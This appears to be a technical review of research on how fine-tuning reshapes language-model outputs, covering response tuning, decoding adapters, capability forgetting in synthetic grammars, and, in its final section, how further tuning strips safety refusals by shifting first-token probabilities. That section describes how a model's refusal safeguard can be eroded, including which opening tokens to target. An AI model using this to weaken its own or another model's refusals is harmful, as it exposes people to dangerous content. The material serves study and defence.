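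A better explanation is that base models already connect requests with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model, given an instruction, assigned the right answer a higher probability than the answer to another, randomly chosen instruction. Ordinary SFT did not improve this rate, which went from 80.4% to 77.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 74.5% to 74.3% for OLMo-7B. The test is easy, since most random answers are about something else, and it favours short answers because it compares the probabilities of complete answers.

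If a base model already ranks answers correctly, tuning can turn it into an assistant just by raising the weight of all answers relative to other text. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.001, a fluent answer to some other question 0.0001, and off-format text the remaining 0.9989. If tuning multiplies the weight of both answers by 100,000 and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. The right answer is now the most likely, although training never linked it to the question, and the rescaling alone shrinks all the off-format continuations by the same factor.

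The win rates aren't enough to confirm that this happened, because the models always chose their most likely token. If an off-format opening has a probability of 0.30 and an assistant-style one 0.25, raising the second to 0.31 is enough to change every answer, even though the off-format opening would still be almost as likely as before.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested response tuning on four newer base models, using three sets of answers. Human raters found 1% to 6% of the untuned models' responses acceptable, compared with 81% to 97% after response tuning and 86% to 99% after ordinary SFT. Including the instructions in training, as SFT does, helped most with exact requirements. On a test that breaks each instruction into separate demands, Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of the demands before tuning, 69% after response tuning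 and 77% after SFT.

The same study added 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers, again without the requests that had prompted them. With LIMA answers, this raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate for unsafe requests from 24% to 72%. Refusals of harmless requests that sound unsafe rose only from 14% to 20%. The refusals mentioned the safety rules behind them, but the training data contained no requests, so the base model must already have associated refusals with dangerous requests. This association was weaker in some models. Mistral-7B refused only 41% of unsafe requests after training on the same mixture, compared with 69% when the training data also included the requests.

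### Training on a single task

Response tuning still trains a model on a broad range of good answers. The single-task results suggest that a model can answer like an assistant without that range. After training on 571 poems, Llama-2-7B answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose.

Most answers from the maths-tuned model still ended with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. When an instruction closely resembled a school maths problem, the whole answer followed the training style. This fits Ren and Sutherland's account, in which a training example affects similar prompts most. Across a wider range of prompts, the models seem to have learned from the poems and maths solutions to respond to the request and then stop.

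The chess-tuned models were the exception. They wrote chess games in response to almost everything, perhaps because, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest, nearly all games start with one of a few moves. A model can learn such an opening well enough to make it the most likely output after any prompt. Chess tuning therefore also replaced the base model's usual off-format text, but with chess games instead of answers. The output changed a lot, even though the win rate of 2.1% was close to the untuned model's.

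### An adapter with three rules

Hewitt and colleagues also changed Llama-2-7B's output without any training. At each step, a short program gives every token w a score r(w), which adjusts the base model's probability:

p(w) = p_base(w) × exp(r(w)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the same as adding r(w) to the token's logit. The scores come from three rules:

- The score of the token that ends the text rises steadily with the length of the answer, reaching 15 after 250 tokens.
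- Every token already used gets −1.5.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. Eight go down by 3 to 6, and seven go up by 1.

| Adapter | Win rate against instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|
| No rules (base model) | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the ending rule | 10.4% |
| Without the repetition rule | 14.3% |
| Without the fixed token scores | 16.3% |

The rule whose removal did the most damage only boosts the end token. After 100 tokens, it adds 6 to that token's logit, which multiplies its weight by about 400. Suppose the base model gives 0.01 to ending the text, 0.50 to starting another question and 0.49 to everything else. With this rule alone, the probabilities become 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Starting another question loses four-fifths of its probability only because the end token gained weight, and the other alternatives shrink by the same proportion.

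Whether the repetition rule suppresses used tokens depends on what else changes. Lowering the score of every used token by 1.5 has the same effect as raising the score of every unused token by 1.5. If this were the only rule, the probabilities of all used tokens would shrink by the same factor, and those tokens would count as outcompeted. Combined with the ending rule, it does suppress them, because their probabilities then shrink by a factor 4.5 times as large as the factor for unused tokens. The published code also treats the tokens in the user's request as used, which discourages the model from repeating the question.

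The clearest suppression is in the fixed scores, which make eight tokens between 20 and 400 times less likely relative to tokens with no score. Three are punctuation tokens from the markers between turns: a vertical bar, and an angle bracket with and without a space before it. Others include "I", "We" and "should", which the team found the base model used in mistaken refusals. Seven other tokens, mostly for lists, headings and line breaks, become only 2.7 times more likely. The ablation removed both groups together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

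Without these fixed scores, the adapter still won 16.3% of comparisons, so about two-thirds of its gain over the base model did not depend on adjusting the scores of particular words. The answers were often mediocre, though. Hewitt and colleagues print three examples and say only one answers the question well.

### Inserting a few words

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) combines a large base model with a small tuned one. The base model writes the answer until the probability of its most likely token drops below a threshold, 0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests. The small model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The method relies on the fact that base and tuned models tend to disagree where the base model is uncertain. When Llama-2-70b's top token had a probability below 0.1 on school maths problems, its tuned version preferred a different token more than 90% of the time.

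On eleven benchmarks, the base model Gemma-2-27b scored 12.4% on average and a small tuned model, Gemma-2-2b-it, scored 55.7%. When the two generated answers together, they scored 70.3%, close to the large tuned model's 74.4%, although the small model supplied only about 5% of the tokens. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, the base model solved 6.7% of the problems alone and the small model solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%, so the base model's low score didn't mean that it lacked the ability.

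In one example, Llama-2-70b was asked how many slices of apple three people ate. It gave a wrong sum and then started repeating the question. With the inserted words, its answer opened with "Great, let's solve this problem step by step", reached the correct total and ended. The small model also controls when the answer ends, so some of the gain may have the same cause as the gain from the adapter's ending rule.

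A small share of tokens can have a large influence. In a 200-token answer, 5% is ten tokens, and the method places them where the base model is least certain and therefore easiest to redirect. But taking those tokens from a larger tuned model helped little, while using a larger base model helped a lot. This suggests that most of the content came from the base model.

Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama-3-70B and a small tuned model to measure its effect on the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Most of the inserted words came early in the answer. The branching factor fell quickly on everyday instructions and more slowly on exam questions. Base models' output also narrows without inserted words, so the useful comparison is with an answer of the same length that has none.

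The prefix results suggest how tuning could remove off-format text from samples while changing little beyond the first few words. Suppose a base model begins a response in an assistant's style 5% of the time, and 90% of those responses continue as proper answers. If tuning raises the probability of such openings to 99% but doesn't change how the model continues from any opening, including an off-format one, proper answers rise from 4.5% of responses to 89%.

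### Whether pretraining had already taught the format

These base models may have seen instructions and answers during pretraining, in which case the small changes only brought back a format the models had already learned. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include such data, and they couldn't rule it out for Llama-2-7B. So they repeated the training experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers say they didn't intentionally include instruction-tuning data, and got similar results.

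An and colleagues also found the effect in OLMo-7B, but it was weaker. The response-tuned model won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary SFT version. After training that included refusals, it refused 68% of the requests in a test of harmful instructions, compared with 97% for the SFT version.

Their second reply is that untuned models would answer properly if their training data contained a lot of text in the chat format. This argument is weak because a model could know the format well and still be more likely to produce other kinds of text, as the experiments on small changes suggest.

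Even OLMo's training data may contain questions and answers. An and colleagues suggest that models learn to handle instructions by training on sources such as Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The OLMo results therefore make deliberate instruction tuning an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that a model could learn to answer without training on any questions and answers. The source of the ability matters less for off-format text, because assistant answers displaced that text either way.

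### How much more ordinary tuning does

The off-format text is certainly still available with the adapter and the inserted words, because removing the rules or the small model restores the base model exactly. The same is true of a prompt that An and colleagues tested, which contained a description of a helpful assistant and four sample answers without their questions. This prompt worked about as well as a version that included the questions.

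These results don't show that ordinary SFT only displaces off-format text, because SFT changes the weights and its loss can also directly lower the probability of off-format openings. An and colleagues also found that tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's test scores. Its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning was 59.9 before tuning, 54.1 after response tuning on 52,000 answers, and 56.2 after SFT on the complete pairs. Its score in school maths fell from 55.7 to 43.6 after response tuning and to 51.0 after SFT. A different style of answer may explain part of these losses, but a change that affected only the choice between assistant answers and off-format text should not have caused them.

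More recent work has measured how much information it takes to adapt a base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, examine the claim that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in the first stage of training, while later training mostly selects a format. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights:

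C(task, score | model) = the smallest length of P such that P, using the model, reaches the score

The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the team searched for short programs that work, whose length gives an upper limit. They tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on maths, translation and instruction following. Programs of up to 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up about 90,000 times as much space.

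Programs had to be far longer, typically megabytes to gigabytes, before a base model's scores levelled off at their best. Models that had been through the later training stages reached the same scores with much shorter programs. This supports critics of the hypothesis, who point out that many tasks need a lot of further training before performance stops improving. It also suggests that the later stages do more than select a format.

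You can't tell from a program's length which outputs it makes more or less likely. Hewitt and colleagues' adapter is a few dozen lines of code, yet it makes the text more likely to end and suppresses eight particular tokens. Even if SFT made only a small change to a model, it could strongly suppress some outputs.

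## Controlled experiments on capabilities that seem to disappear

A tuned model that fails a test it used to pass may have lost the ability, or may still have it but no longer show it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that these cases can't be distinguished by accuracy at a single point in training. It also summarises work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that had seemed lost. This question is hard to study in published models because nobody knows exactly what they could do before tuning or which internal features they used. Several teams have therefore built small models, choosing what the models would learn and what tuning would take away.

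### A grammar that loses half its rules

Luo and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. Every sentence starts as one of 24 symbols. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, so the finished sentence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol has six alternative rules, and the six resulting pairs work like synonyms. No pair stands for two symbols, so a researcher can work back from a sentence to the only tree of replacements that could have produced it.

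Each sentence uses 15 rules, and the grammar allows about 11 trillion sentences. After a million training steps, the team deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sentences from the reduced grammar, which allows about 344 million sentences, or one in 32,768 of the originals. The tuning data introduced no new rules and never used the deleted ones, but the loss contained no penalty for using them.

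The team tracked three measures:

- For generation, the model wrote 8,192 sentences at each checkpoint, and the team counted how many of the rules in them were deleted ones.
- For internal similarity, the team took a sentence built from kept rules, swapped one rule for a deleted synonym and compared the final layer's activity for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the deleted rule as a synonym.
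- For prediction in context, the model had to predict the last token of a sentence. The rules leading to that token were kept ones, and all the others were deleted ones, so the model could do well only if it could still interpret deleted rules.

At first, about half the rules in the model's own sentences were ones that the team had deleted. This share soon fell to nearly zero at every level of the tree. But for orders of magnitude more steps, internal similarity stayed close to 1 and prediction in context stayed close to the best possible. Both then got worse at about the same time. A simple classifier trained only on kept rules could identify the symbol behind a deleted rule until late in tuning. Grammars with eight and ten rules per symbol gave the same pattern.

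Competition may be enough to explain the fast change that Luo and colleagues call suppression, since the kept rules went from half of the probability to almost all of it. Only a comparison with another unfavoured output, such as ungrammatical pairs, could show that the probability of the dropped rules fell more than proportionally.

Prompting tuned models with deleted rules didn't make them use those rules again. The team gave the models the first half of a sentence from the original grammar and let them write the rest. After the fast change, the models used almost only kept rules within the second half. The second half also usually fitted the first, so the models could still interpret a beginning that contained deleted rules. Much later in tuning, the second half often didn't fit.

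### Why one change is fast and the other slow

Rules at the bottom of the tree, which pair neighbouring tokens, disappeared from the output first, and the rule at the top disappeared last. The time a rule at level ℓ took to disappear was roughly proportional to r^(ℓ/2), where r is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, the top level takes about 5.2 times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues argue that the training signal is weaker for rules high in the tree because each has only a weak effect on any single token. Their derivation assumes the model's features stay fixed, but a simplified model with fixed features matched the real timing only at the bottom level.

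The learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step, gives better evidence that two different processes are at work. The team used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales updates so that each parameter moves by about η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a parameter moves by about η × t in t steps. If its direction varies at random, most of the movement cancels out, and the typical distance is only η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

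t ≈ d / η for a steady gradient, and t ≈ (d / η)² for a random one

Cutting the learning rate (η) tenfold makes a steady change ten times slower and a random one a hundred times slower. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The generation curves coincided when they rescaled time by η, and the similarity curves when they rescaled it by η². The fast change in generation thus looks like a response to a steady push, while the slow change in similarity looks like accumulated noise from random differences between batches of training sentences.

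The loss could still have caused the slow change by continuing to push down the deleted rules. To check, the team removed a token from the loss once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one (a gap of 8 makes a token about 3,000 times less likely than the top token). The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but internal similarity declined along the same curve as before. Something other than continued pressure on the deleted rules therefore destroyed the features.

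When the weights were pulled strongly enough towards their original values, the model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly but kept the features behind them for the whole run. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could make the features disappear sooner.

These results imply that two tuning runs can change a model's output equally but leave its features in different states. Suppose a developer cuts the learning rate to a tenth and trains for ten times as many steps. The steady changes are about the same, but the features take a hundred times as many steps to decay, so the longer run completes only a tenth of that decay.

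### A bilingual model that stops writing French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French nearly disappeared from its output well before step 100.

To look for internal damage, the researchers compared the model's activity for a French sentence and for the same sentence with its words shuffled. A model that can no longer make sense of French should show similar activity for both. The similarity rose sharply, but only after about 100 steps. From then on, relevant French context also helped the model predict a French sentence little more than irrelevant French context did.

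The team resumed bilingual training from different points in the tuning. The model recovered its old performance in French almost immediately when training resumed from step 100, even though French had already disappeared from its output by then. When training resumed from step 1,000 or later, the model needed nearly as much of it as a model that had seen only English. The first 1,000 steps of tuning covered about 33 million tokens, 1% as much text as the original training. The pattern was similar for English and Turkish, which have less in common than English and French. But the team ran the learning-rate and bounded-loss tests only on the artificial grammar, so noise remains an untested explanation for the loss of French.

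Evidence from larger models is thin. Luo and colleagues tuned the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a published model for writing code, on Python files they had rewritten to use a single style of indentation or text formatting. They report a similar separation only in limited cases, and losing an indentation style is a much smaller matter than losing a language.

### A small change on top of an intact ability

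Two years earlier, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. They studied two kinds of small transformer. They built one kind with Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into network weights, so they knew exactly how the model did its task. They trained the other kind on strings from an artificial grammar.

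In the main task, a model that could count the letter "a" in a string learned to count the letter "b" instead. In some of the tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

Models whose original training had included very few examples of counting "b" showed evidence of wrappers. After these models were tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of their ability to count "a" and damaged their ability to count "b". Removing neurons adds no information, so the tuned network must still have contained the means of counting "a". Simple classifiers could also read the number of "a"s from its intermediate layers.

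The team then retrained the models to count "a".

| Model | Steps to count "a" well again |
|---|---|
| Original training had many examples of counting "b" | 100 to 1,000 |
| Original training had very few examples of counting "b" | About 3,000 |
| Had learned to count "b" but not "a" | 4,500 |

The comparison model reached full accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates. The ability came back at least four times as fast as a model could learn it when the original training had many examples of both letters, but recovery took only about a third less training than learning when "b" had been rare.

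Fine-tuning sometimes damaged the underlying capability as well as adding a wrapper over it. At the higher learning rate, classifiers became worse at reading the number of "a"s from models whose original training had rarely involved "b". This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a higher learning rate makes features decay faster. Jain and colleagues may have found little decay partly because they tuned for only 10,000 steps, whereas the grammar experiments ran for up to 10 million.

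They also trained models to write children's stories and then tuned them to avoid plot twists. In two of the runs, 12% of the tuned model's stories had a twist. After 30 steps of retraining, this rose to 44% in one run and 56% in the other. A control model that had never trained on twists also started at 12% but rose only to 31%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. In that case, the retrained models wrote seven and nine stories with twists, and the control wrote five. The training loss is better evidence, because in the tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

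### Larger models tuned on instructions

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, looked for temporary and lasting losses in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They trained each model on instructions for ten passes through the data. They also trained copies from different stages of tuning on ordinary web text, to return them to the style of the original training. To avoid teaching new facts, they chose passages that the model could already predict easily.

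Copies saved early in tuning then matched or beat the original model on two tests of general knowledge. Copies saved after about four passes for the smaller model, and two for the larger one, still scored lower than the original. This resembles the two stages in the artificial grammar, but the scores changed by only a few percentage points, and nobody examined the features behind the missing answers.

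*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studied a practical model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as it learned to answer science questions. The study measured how much tuning damaged circuits, which are groups of attention heads that work together on a task. The model learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but its existing circuits were damaged more and it forgot more of its earlier abilities. Damage to a circuit doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the features that circuit uses, because a circuit can also fail when the connections between its parts change.

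### When the original model writes the answer

The losses can be large in models that people use. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 tuned models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Further SFT on maths, code or nutrition lowered scores for general capabilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

The team's fix requires no training. The tuned model answers the question, and the parent model then writes the final response, given both the question and that answer.

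| Test | Parent | Tuned model | Parent given the tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, after maths tuning | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Following instructions, after maths tuning | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Questions in a conversation, after code tuning | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Planning, after code tuning | 77.0 | 65.9 | 78.8 |
| Replying in the user's language, after nutrition tuning | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
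| Recognising that a request isn't about food, after nutrition tuning | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

On average, this method kept 92.0% of the gains from tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses. But the parent model never lost its general abilities, so the recovery doesn't show that the tuned model still had them. When the tuned nutrition models received their own answers as context instead, they replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time.

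The nutrition models show how training answers can crowd out other output. Tang and colleagues trained them on 40,000 meal descriptions in English. The models' instructions told them to reply in the user's language and to point out requests unrelated to food, yet a tuned model gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". The researchers counted a reply as English if it contained phrases such as "contributes about", which the output instructions had suggested. A score of 1.9% on this measure means that the models almost always used the English wording, but not necessarily that they could no longer understand or write the other languages. Training only raised the probability of the English wording, so competition from that wording could explain the loss.

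Reinforcement learning seems to have a weaker effect. Across 11 models, the average instruction-following score was 42.8 before reinforcement learning and 42.6 after. This isn't a controlled comparison, since these models started from different parent models with much lower scores.

### More examples and fewer correct facts

A correct answer to a factual question depends on specific content as well as format. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on factual questions, which they had sorted by how often each base model could already complete the fact correctly. Scores peaked after training on 240 examples, and models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse.

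Training on unfamiliar facts did the most harm. Llama-3-8B averaged 45.5% on questions about similar topics after training on 1,920 examples it hadn't been able to answer, compared with 57.5% after training on facts it had sometimes got right.

To see how the predictions had changed, the team took the tuned model's ten most likely first tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one in each model. This removes the effect of common words such as "the", which tuning makes less likely as the start of an answer. The difference between the two models' rescaled probabilities grew as the data increased beyond 240 examples, especially for unfamiliar facts. Scaling all ten probabilities by the same factor would have produced no difference, so some possible answers must have gained or lost probability relative to others. The comparison doesn't show whether the correct ones were suppressed.

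Ye and colleagues then examined the weights. The 1% of parameters that changed most accounted for more than 70% of the total change. The team reset the most-changed parameters of Llama-3-8B to their original values, without further training, and measured the average score again. The table shows the results for the model trained on 1,920 examples of unfamiliar facts.

| Parameters reset | Score |
|---|---|
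| None | 45.0 |
| 5% | 49.9 |
| 20% | 54.8 |
| 40% | 55.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 |

Resetting 20% of the parameters undid about 92% of the total change, yet it raised the score by almost 10 points. Scores on the training questions also improved, so much of the change hadn't helped the model learn its training data.

The model can't have lost the facts when its score collapsed at 60%, because almost 99% of the total change had been undone by then. More likely, it stopped giving answers in the short form that the test required. A network very close to the base model can therefore score near zero.

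Unlike removing neurons, this procedure copies information back from the base model, so it can't show that the tuned network still contained the facts. It does show that the changes that caused most of the damage were largely separate from those that taught the answer format.

### Telling a hidden ability from a lost one

An ability can disappear from a model's output in at least three ways. The model may not select it for the current prompt, although another prompt would bring it out. Training may have suppressed the output after every ordinary prompt but left the underlying features intact. Or those features may have decayed. The table shows what different tests should find in each case. "Suppression" here has the meaning Luo and colleagues give it, so a proportional fall is enough.

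| Condition | Different prompt | Internal features | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not selected | Brings the ability back | Intact | Little or none needed |
| Output suppressed | Makes little difference | Intact | Brings it back quickly |
| Features decayed | Makes little difference | Damaged | Almost as slow as learning it for the first time |

Two other studies suggest that models often fail to select an ability they still have. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) attribute many drops in performance to a lost connection between a task and knowledge the model still has. Early training on a new task can break this connection. Freezing the model's bottom layers considerably reduced these drops in four settings where models learned one task after another. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and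 Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) links forgetting to changes in which internal function an input activates. Training that kept the mapping from inputs to functions stable reduced forgetting of general abilities.

In the artificial grammar, the deleted rules were suppressed for most of fine-tuning. Including deleted rules in the prompt didn't make the model produce them, but it still used them to interpret context. This prediction test is stronger evidence than a classifier applied to the model's internal activity, because a classifier can detect information that the model no longer uses.

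Relearning time is harder to interpret because it depends on both the features and how unlikely the output has become. When Luo and colleagues retrained one tuned model on the full grammar, relearning took longer the later in tuning it started, even while the features were intact. The rules at the bottom of the tree always took longer to relearn than a new network needed to learn them, because training first had to undo the fall in their probability. A model with intact features relearned the three higher levels much faster than a new network learned them. Fast relearning therefore shows that the network still had support for the ability, but slow relearning doesn't prove that the support was lost.

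### How far the artificial grammars can be trusted

The grammar experiments can show that an ability may disappear from a model's output and from its features at very different times. This is possible because the researcher knows every rule of the grammar and can check exactly which ones the model uses, which can't be done for an ability such as understanding French.

Their timings are less likely to carry over to practical models. The grammar models had only 12.6 million parameters. They were also tuned on new sentences at every step with a constant learning rate, some for ten times as long as their original training. In practice, developers usually tune for a few passes over a limited set of examples and lower the learning rate as they go.

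Deleting rules also teaches a model nothing new. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the model first lost the ability to use that level and those above it. It then relearned them one by one, much more slowly than its initial adjustment. Most practical tuning combines narrowing with new learning, so some features may change because the model is learning the new task.

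The scaling rule still gives a rough check on which explanation is plausible. Most of the bilingual model's internal damage occurred between steps 100 and 1,000, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. The nutrition and factual-question models used a peak rate of 10⁻⁵. If the noise rule held for the bilingual model, the same damage at 10⁻⁵ would take 36 times as many steps, occurring between steps 3,600 and 36,000.

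The nutrition models trained for only 1,570 steps, and the models trained on 1,920 factual questions trained for only 240 steps. Model size and batch size also matter, so the comparison is loose. But losses that appeared so early are unlikely to be noise and are more plausibly a direct effect of the training examples.

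## What happens to refusals when a safety-trained model is tuned again

Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. If someone later tunes that model on school maths or customer emails, the new data usually contains no refusals, so refusals can become less likely, like any other type of output missing from the data. Losing refusals matters more than most such losses because the model may give a harmful answer instead.

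### A few words open most refusals

Models' refusals vary much less in wording than their answers to ordinary questions. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two instruction-tuned models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless instructions and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

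The first token is often enough to identify a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) collected more than 36,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The model began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", but 1.7% of its other answers, most of which began with "The" or "To". By these figures, about 87% of the answers that began with "I" were refusals.

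Because most refusals begin with one of a few phrases, fine-tuning on ordinary answers can make them less likely by favouring other first words. Once a model has written one of those words, it has usually started to answer, so a change in the scores of a few opening tokens can affect nearly every refusal at once. Refusals are also easier to measure than harmful answers, because a short list of openings covers most of the probability of refusing, while harmful answers can take thousands of forms.

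### How far the openings fall

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how likely five models that can write code were to begin their response to a harmful request with a refusal. They added up the probabilities of 22 refusal openings. The average total was between 0.52 and 0.92 before further tuning, depending on the model, and between 0.03 and 0.07 after tuning on harmful examples. Adding a defence to the same training kept the total between 0.34 and 0.77, preventing 63% to 83% of the loss.

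Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, tracked the most likely first token during harmful tuning. Initially, it was "I" for every harmful prompt they tested in two Llama models and for about 85% of the prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. Within 10 to 25 training steps, "Sure" had replaced it in almost every case. A change in rank can look more sudden than the underlying change in probability, but the team also measured the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". This difference fell as the models began to comply and stayed fairly stable when the team tuned a model on a harmless example.

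A tuned model can begin with a refusal and still produce harmful content. Tian and colleagues tuned one model on a different set of harmful code examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. The probability of a refusal opening was still above 0.3 for every request, yet in 83 cases the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. This happened even for 22 of the 32 requests where the probability was above 0.9. The total probability of refusal openings can therefore greatly overstate how often a tuned model refuses.

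### After tuning on harmless data

Refusals can also become rarer when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets that left out safety-related questions. After tuning on either dataset, both models fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests.

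The results also varied between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another. Part of that spread came from randomness in sampling the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. So one run is not enough to establish a difference of a few percentage points.

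It is less certain how much of the rise came from a loss of trained refusals. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but the versions it links to are base models. If the team started from those, some of the rise may reflect a base model learning to answer requests.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, started from instruction-tuned versions and found more mixed results. They tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard, a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, judged harmful. For each task, it uses the version of the model that did best on that task.

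| Model | Before tuning | School maths | Science with reasoning | One-letter science answers | True-or-false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Tuning on harmless data made some models look safer and others less safe. Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. The result also depended on the test questions. After maths tuning, Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer than before on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another.

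The two highest figures in the table are misleading. After training on one-letter answers, the Qwen models often replied to unsafe questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe. The models had stopped refusing, but their single-letter replies contained no dangerous information.

A fall in refusals can mean several things, so researchers have to count refusals, safe answers, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 unsafe requests and answers the other ten safely. After tuning, it refuses 40, answers 30 safely, gives five harmful answers and replies to 25 with a single letter. Refusals have fallen by 50, but only five replies are harmful. A judge that mistook every single-letter reply for a harmful answer would report 30 harmful answers.

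Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw such differences when they scored models tuned on general instructions with both Llama Guard and a judge that separates refusal from compliance. The judge generally counted more replies as compliant than Llama Guard counted as harmful, so some replies were safe without being refusals. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Fraser and colleagues likewise found that the judge could count a request for hate speech as fulfilled when the text was essentially harmless.

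### Boosted answers or a push against refusing

When the tuning data are harmful, the training loss pushes directly against refusals. After a harmful request, a safety-trained model might give its usual refusal token a probability of 0.90. Cross-entropy pushes down every token except the target in proportion to its probability, so it pushes the refusal token down 90 times as hard as an alternative with a probability of 0.01.

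With harmless data, this direct push almost disappears. After a question about state capitals, the same token might have a probability of 0.001, which makes the push on it 900 times weaker. Any drop in refusals of dangerous requests must then come mainly from changes to parameters that different prompts share. If training makes the openings of ordinary answers more likely after every kind of prompt, those openings could make refusals rarer just by taking up more of the probability.

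Fraser and colleagues tested whether the loss of refusals depended on the content of the training answers or would follow from any further training. They kept the questions, replaced the human-written answers with ones the Llama model had written itself, and tuned the model on those. Compliance with unsafe requests rose much less, and for one set of questions it fell at first. This is probably because, when answers are sampled at the model's own probabilities, each token is the target as often as the model predicts, so the gradient's upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Human-written answers don't match those probabilities, so they change the model more. The experiment shows that most of the added compliance comes from training on answers that differ from the model's own, but not whether that training boosts answering or suppresses refusal, since both effects shrink when the answers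 match the model's predictions.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that how much safety a model loses depends on the direction of the change, from restraint towards answering, as well as on the harmfulness of the data.

Hu and colleagues used a similar idea to protect models. For each training example, they estimated how much one update on it would lower the logit of "I" relative to "Sure" after a single harmful prompt, and they removed the examples with the largest estimated effect. After Llama-3.1-8B was tuned on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples, it refused only 2% of harmful requests. With the filter, it refused 99% and did just as well on its intended task. Most of the drop in refusals therefore came from examples whose updates worked against refusal, and the ordinary examples did little damage.

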